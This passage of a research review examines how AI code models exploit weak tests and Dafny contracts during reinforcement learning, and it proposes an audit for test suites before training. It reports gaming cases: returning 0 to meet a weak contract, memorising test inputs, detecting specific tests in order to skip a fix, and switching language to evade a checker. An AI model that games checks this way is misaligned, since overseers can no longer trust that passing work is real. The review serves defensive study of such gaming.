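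That is the best evidence for the average view, since the main comparison was preregistered and two other model families gave similar results. But the models were small, the programs were short, and 400 training steps may not be enough for a model to find rare exploits. On inspection, about half of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded were not clearly wrong.

Larger tasks give a model more ways to pass without doing the work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, and repeatedly revise them to pass visible tests. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised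 the test inputs. More revision didn't remove the gap, and sometimes made the worst cases worse. This is only indirect evidence about rewards, because the agents were searching for code that passed, not being trained, and some of the gap probably comes from ordinary bugs in connecting features rather than from gaming the tests.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They describe one case that resembles training on weak properties, in which models had to infer a logical rule from examples but the checker tested only the labels the rule assigned. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

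The average false-accept rate predicts early training reasonably well, while the model still writes the kinds of program on which the rate was measured. It becomes less reliable the longer training runs and the more freedom the task allows. For a long run, a 5% rate spread over many unrelated mistakes is probably safer than a 2% rate that comes from a single easy shortcut.

### Properties that punish correct programs

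An unsound property usually does a different kind of harm, by withholding the reward from correct programs. Egashira and colleagues tried an extreme case in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first this meant nearly all correct answers, but it mostly just slowed learning. One model learned to answer in Chinese and another inserted repeated words that confused the language detector, but both still had to get the arithmetic right.

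Errors also do somewhat less harm when they are random. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison from the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, with J at 0.3 in both conditions. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

Some false properties, however, reject every correct program on some inputs. With dates drawn uniformly, the false property about ISO years rejects a correct program in about 21% of runs of 100 inputs. The correct program earns 0.79 on average, while a program that makes the same mistake as the property on the exceptional dates earns 1, so the reward favours repeating the test writer's mistake. If a false property fails on most inputs, no correct program passes, and a model learns nothing useful from the task. This is easy to notice because the task's pass rate drops to zero or close to it.

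Rewarding the share of properties that a program satisfies prevents one false property from cancelling the whole reward, but it also gives credit to wrong programs. If the properties are "in order" and "same counts", a sorting program that always returns 000 would earn half the reward for satisfying the first. For ordinary tests, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that rewarding the share passed did not reliably beat rewarding only programs that passed them all. Partial credit gave the models more frequent feedback, but it didn't consistently move them towards programs that passed every test.

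### Reward earned from weak contracts

Tan's run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how a model can exploit its specifications. The run raised the model's average reward on held-out tasks from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. The model received a task description, a Dafny contract and an empty method to fill in. It earned a reward of 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and nothing if the model changed the contract or switched off verification.

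The contract for one held-out task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0 and earned the full reward. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract defined a helper function that computes a·b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value, so the model just called the helper.

Only the first contract is weak. The second allows exactly one output for each input, so it is complete, and the model's program is correct. The second contract would get full marks on every measure of strength, yet the model earned the reward without working anything out. A suite used as a reward therefore needs a check for leaked answers as well as a measure of strength.

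Tan found these cases by inspecting the outputs for five held-out tasks, so nobody knows how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts. To remove them, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score the tasks in a wider collection for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. Training on these reached 24.7% at best and ended at 9.7%. The drop from 58.1% doesn't measure the effect of the shortcuts, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new collection drew on other sources.

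A later run reached 31.1%. It used a larger model and allowed four attempts with the verifier's error messages in between, so the improvement can't be credited to better contracts.

The filtered tasks also gave the model less to learn from. GRPO gets a useful signal only if some of the programs sampled for a task pass and others fail. If each passes with probability p, a group of K programs contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p<sup>K</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are right and it writes eight at a time. With a complete suite, 8% of groups are mixed. With a suite that also accepts 5% of the wrong programs, 39% are mixed, but five out of six programs that pass are wrong. Strengthening a suite can therefore stall training on hard tasks, and the remedy is to start with easier tasks while keeping the suite strong.

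### Training the writer of specifications

Training can reward strength itself. In SpecRL, Huang and colleagues train a model to write specifications. The model receives a finished Dafny program without its contract and must supply one, along with the annotations the verifier needs to prove it. The program stays fixed, and the reward depends on how tightly the contract describes it.

The reward uses input-output pairs that the program could never produce. A language model first proposes inputs, usually five per program, and the system runs the program to get the real outputs. The model then suggests up to three wrong outputs for each input, aimed at mistakes that a loose contract might permit. Because the programs are deterministic, any output that differs from the real one is impossible for that input. As a check, the existing reference contract must accept all the real pairs.

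For the program that finds the largest element of an array, and returns −1 if the array is empty, four such pairs are:

| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

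For a non-empty array, the weak contract requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects one wrong output in four, so it scores 0.25. The stronger contract also requires the result to be in the array, which raises the score to 0.75. Neither contract restricts the result for an empty array, so both accept 99 in that case.

The full reward has four stages, and a contract must pass each one to earn anything from the next. It earns 0.05 if the system can extract Dafny code from the answer, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to a further 0.50 in proportion to the wrong outputs it rejects. If both contracts verify, the weak one earns 0.625 in total and the stronger one 0.875. Contracts such as "ensures true" earn nothing, and neither do answers that alter the program or add unproved assumptions.

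A contract may reject every wrong output because it is strong or because the collection of wrong outputs is poor. Huang and colleagues therefore use an enhancement loop to build the collection. A language model reviews the contract and the results so far, then describes impossible behaviour that the contract might still accept. The system generates more pairs from these descriptions and repeats the process until the model rates the collection as adequate. The final collection had 58,256 wrong outputs for 5,002 programs and cost about $250 to build.

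They compared SpecRL with two baselines that used the same starting models. One had only supervised training, and the other earned the last part of its reward only if its contract provably implied the reference, as in Re:Form. For the models with 7 billion parameters, given eight attempts at each of 232 longer programs, the results were:

| Training | Contracts verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
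|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Reward for implying the reference | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

The middle column favours SpecRL somewhat, because the same procedure produced the wrong outputs for both training and evaluation. It must also include contracts that failed to verify, because the rejection rates are higher than the verification rates. SpecRL also leads slightly in the last column, which is a more independent check.

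The search method whose reference contract never specifies when the answer must be "found" shows why a graded reward can help. The reference rejects only two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained against it added a rule that covers only the first item, and the resulting contract rejected five. That contract was already stronger than the reference, so strengthening it further would have earned no more reward. SpecRL's contract covered every item and rejected all eight.

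Rewarding strength alone would be a mistake. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer contracts passed verification than with supervised training alone. The model had learned to write contracts that rule out many outputs but can't be proved, and some of them may be false.

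### An audit before training

None of these results yields a single level of strength that is always sufficient, because the requirement depends on how often the model is right and on which mistakes it makes. It's still possible to check a suite before spending money on training:

1. Run the suite with many inputs on several correct, independently written programs for each task. Repair or remove any property that rejects one of them.
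2. Compute the mutation score on faults that someone other than the suite's author made, and read the survivors.
3. Sample programs from the model that will be trained, and measure the false-accept rate separately for easy, medium and hard tasks.
4. Search deliberately for a wrong program that passes, beginning with the simplest.

There is good evidence that the first step is needed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write tests to block wrong patches for real Python projects, and 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct patch. Using several correct programs also guards against properties that just copy one program's arbitrary choices.

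The evidence for the second step is Xu and Tao's finding that a suite can catch every fault its author devised and miss half of those an outsider devised. No study has shown that a mutation score predicts how training will turn out, so the surviving mutants matter more here than the score.

Zhang provides direct evidence for the third. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. That count predicted which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (0.79 after allowing for difficulty). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly given reward. But a mistake that appears in only 1% of a model's programs for a task will be absent from a sample of 16 85% of the time.

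The fourth step is to search for those rarer mistakes. Rajan asked language models to write patches that passed the tests for 49 tasks without fixing the reported problem. One patch applied the fix except when it detected that two particular test functions were running. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct one for 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a suite is strong, unless the model searching is at least as capable as the model being trained.

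Every patch found this way needs a comparison with the correct program. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen part of the correct patch, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct patch. The difference in behaviour appeared on an input mentioned in the problem report for only 21.8% of the tasks, so a patch that behaves differently from the correct program isn't always wrong.

Rajan's figures also illustrate the gap between the average and the worst case. In a sample of 873 solutions that had passed their tests and entered a coding agent's training data, a language model judged only 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The tasks were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a deliberate search evidently finds weaknesses far more often than ordinary attempts find them by accident. A long training run probably finds them at a rate somewhere in between.

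For properties, the search can start with programs that return a constant, an empty list or the unchanged input. A program that returns 0 would have immediately exposed the weakness in the Cowbell Packing contract. If such a program passes, the suite isn't ready, however good its average. If more of the model's own passing samples for a task are wrong than right, that task should also stay out of training until someone strengthens its suite.

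An audit can go out of date as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a study, done outside training, in which the share of wrong answers that a language model checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. Property suites may degrade less than a language model checker, but nobody has measured this.

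No published study appears to have measured the strength of several property suites, trained models on them and compared the results. Zhang comes closest but used example tests. Tan's filter relied on a language model's scores for contracts, and SpecRL rewards the writer of the specification. A direct test of the disagreement would train the same model on two sound suites with equal false-accept rates. One suite would accept a single common mistake, and the other would accept many rare ones. If only the average matters, the two trained models should be equally good.
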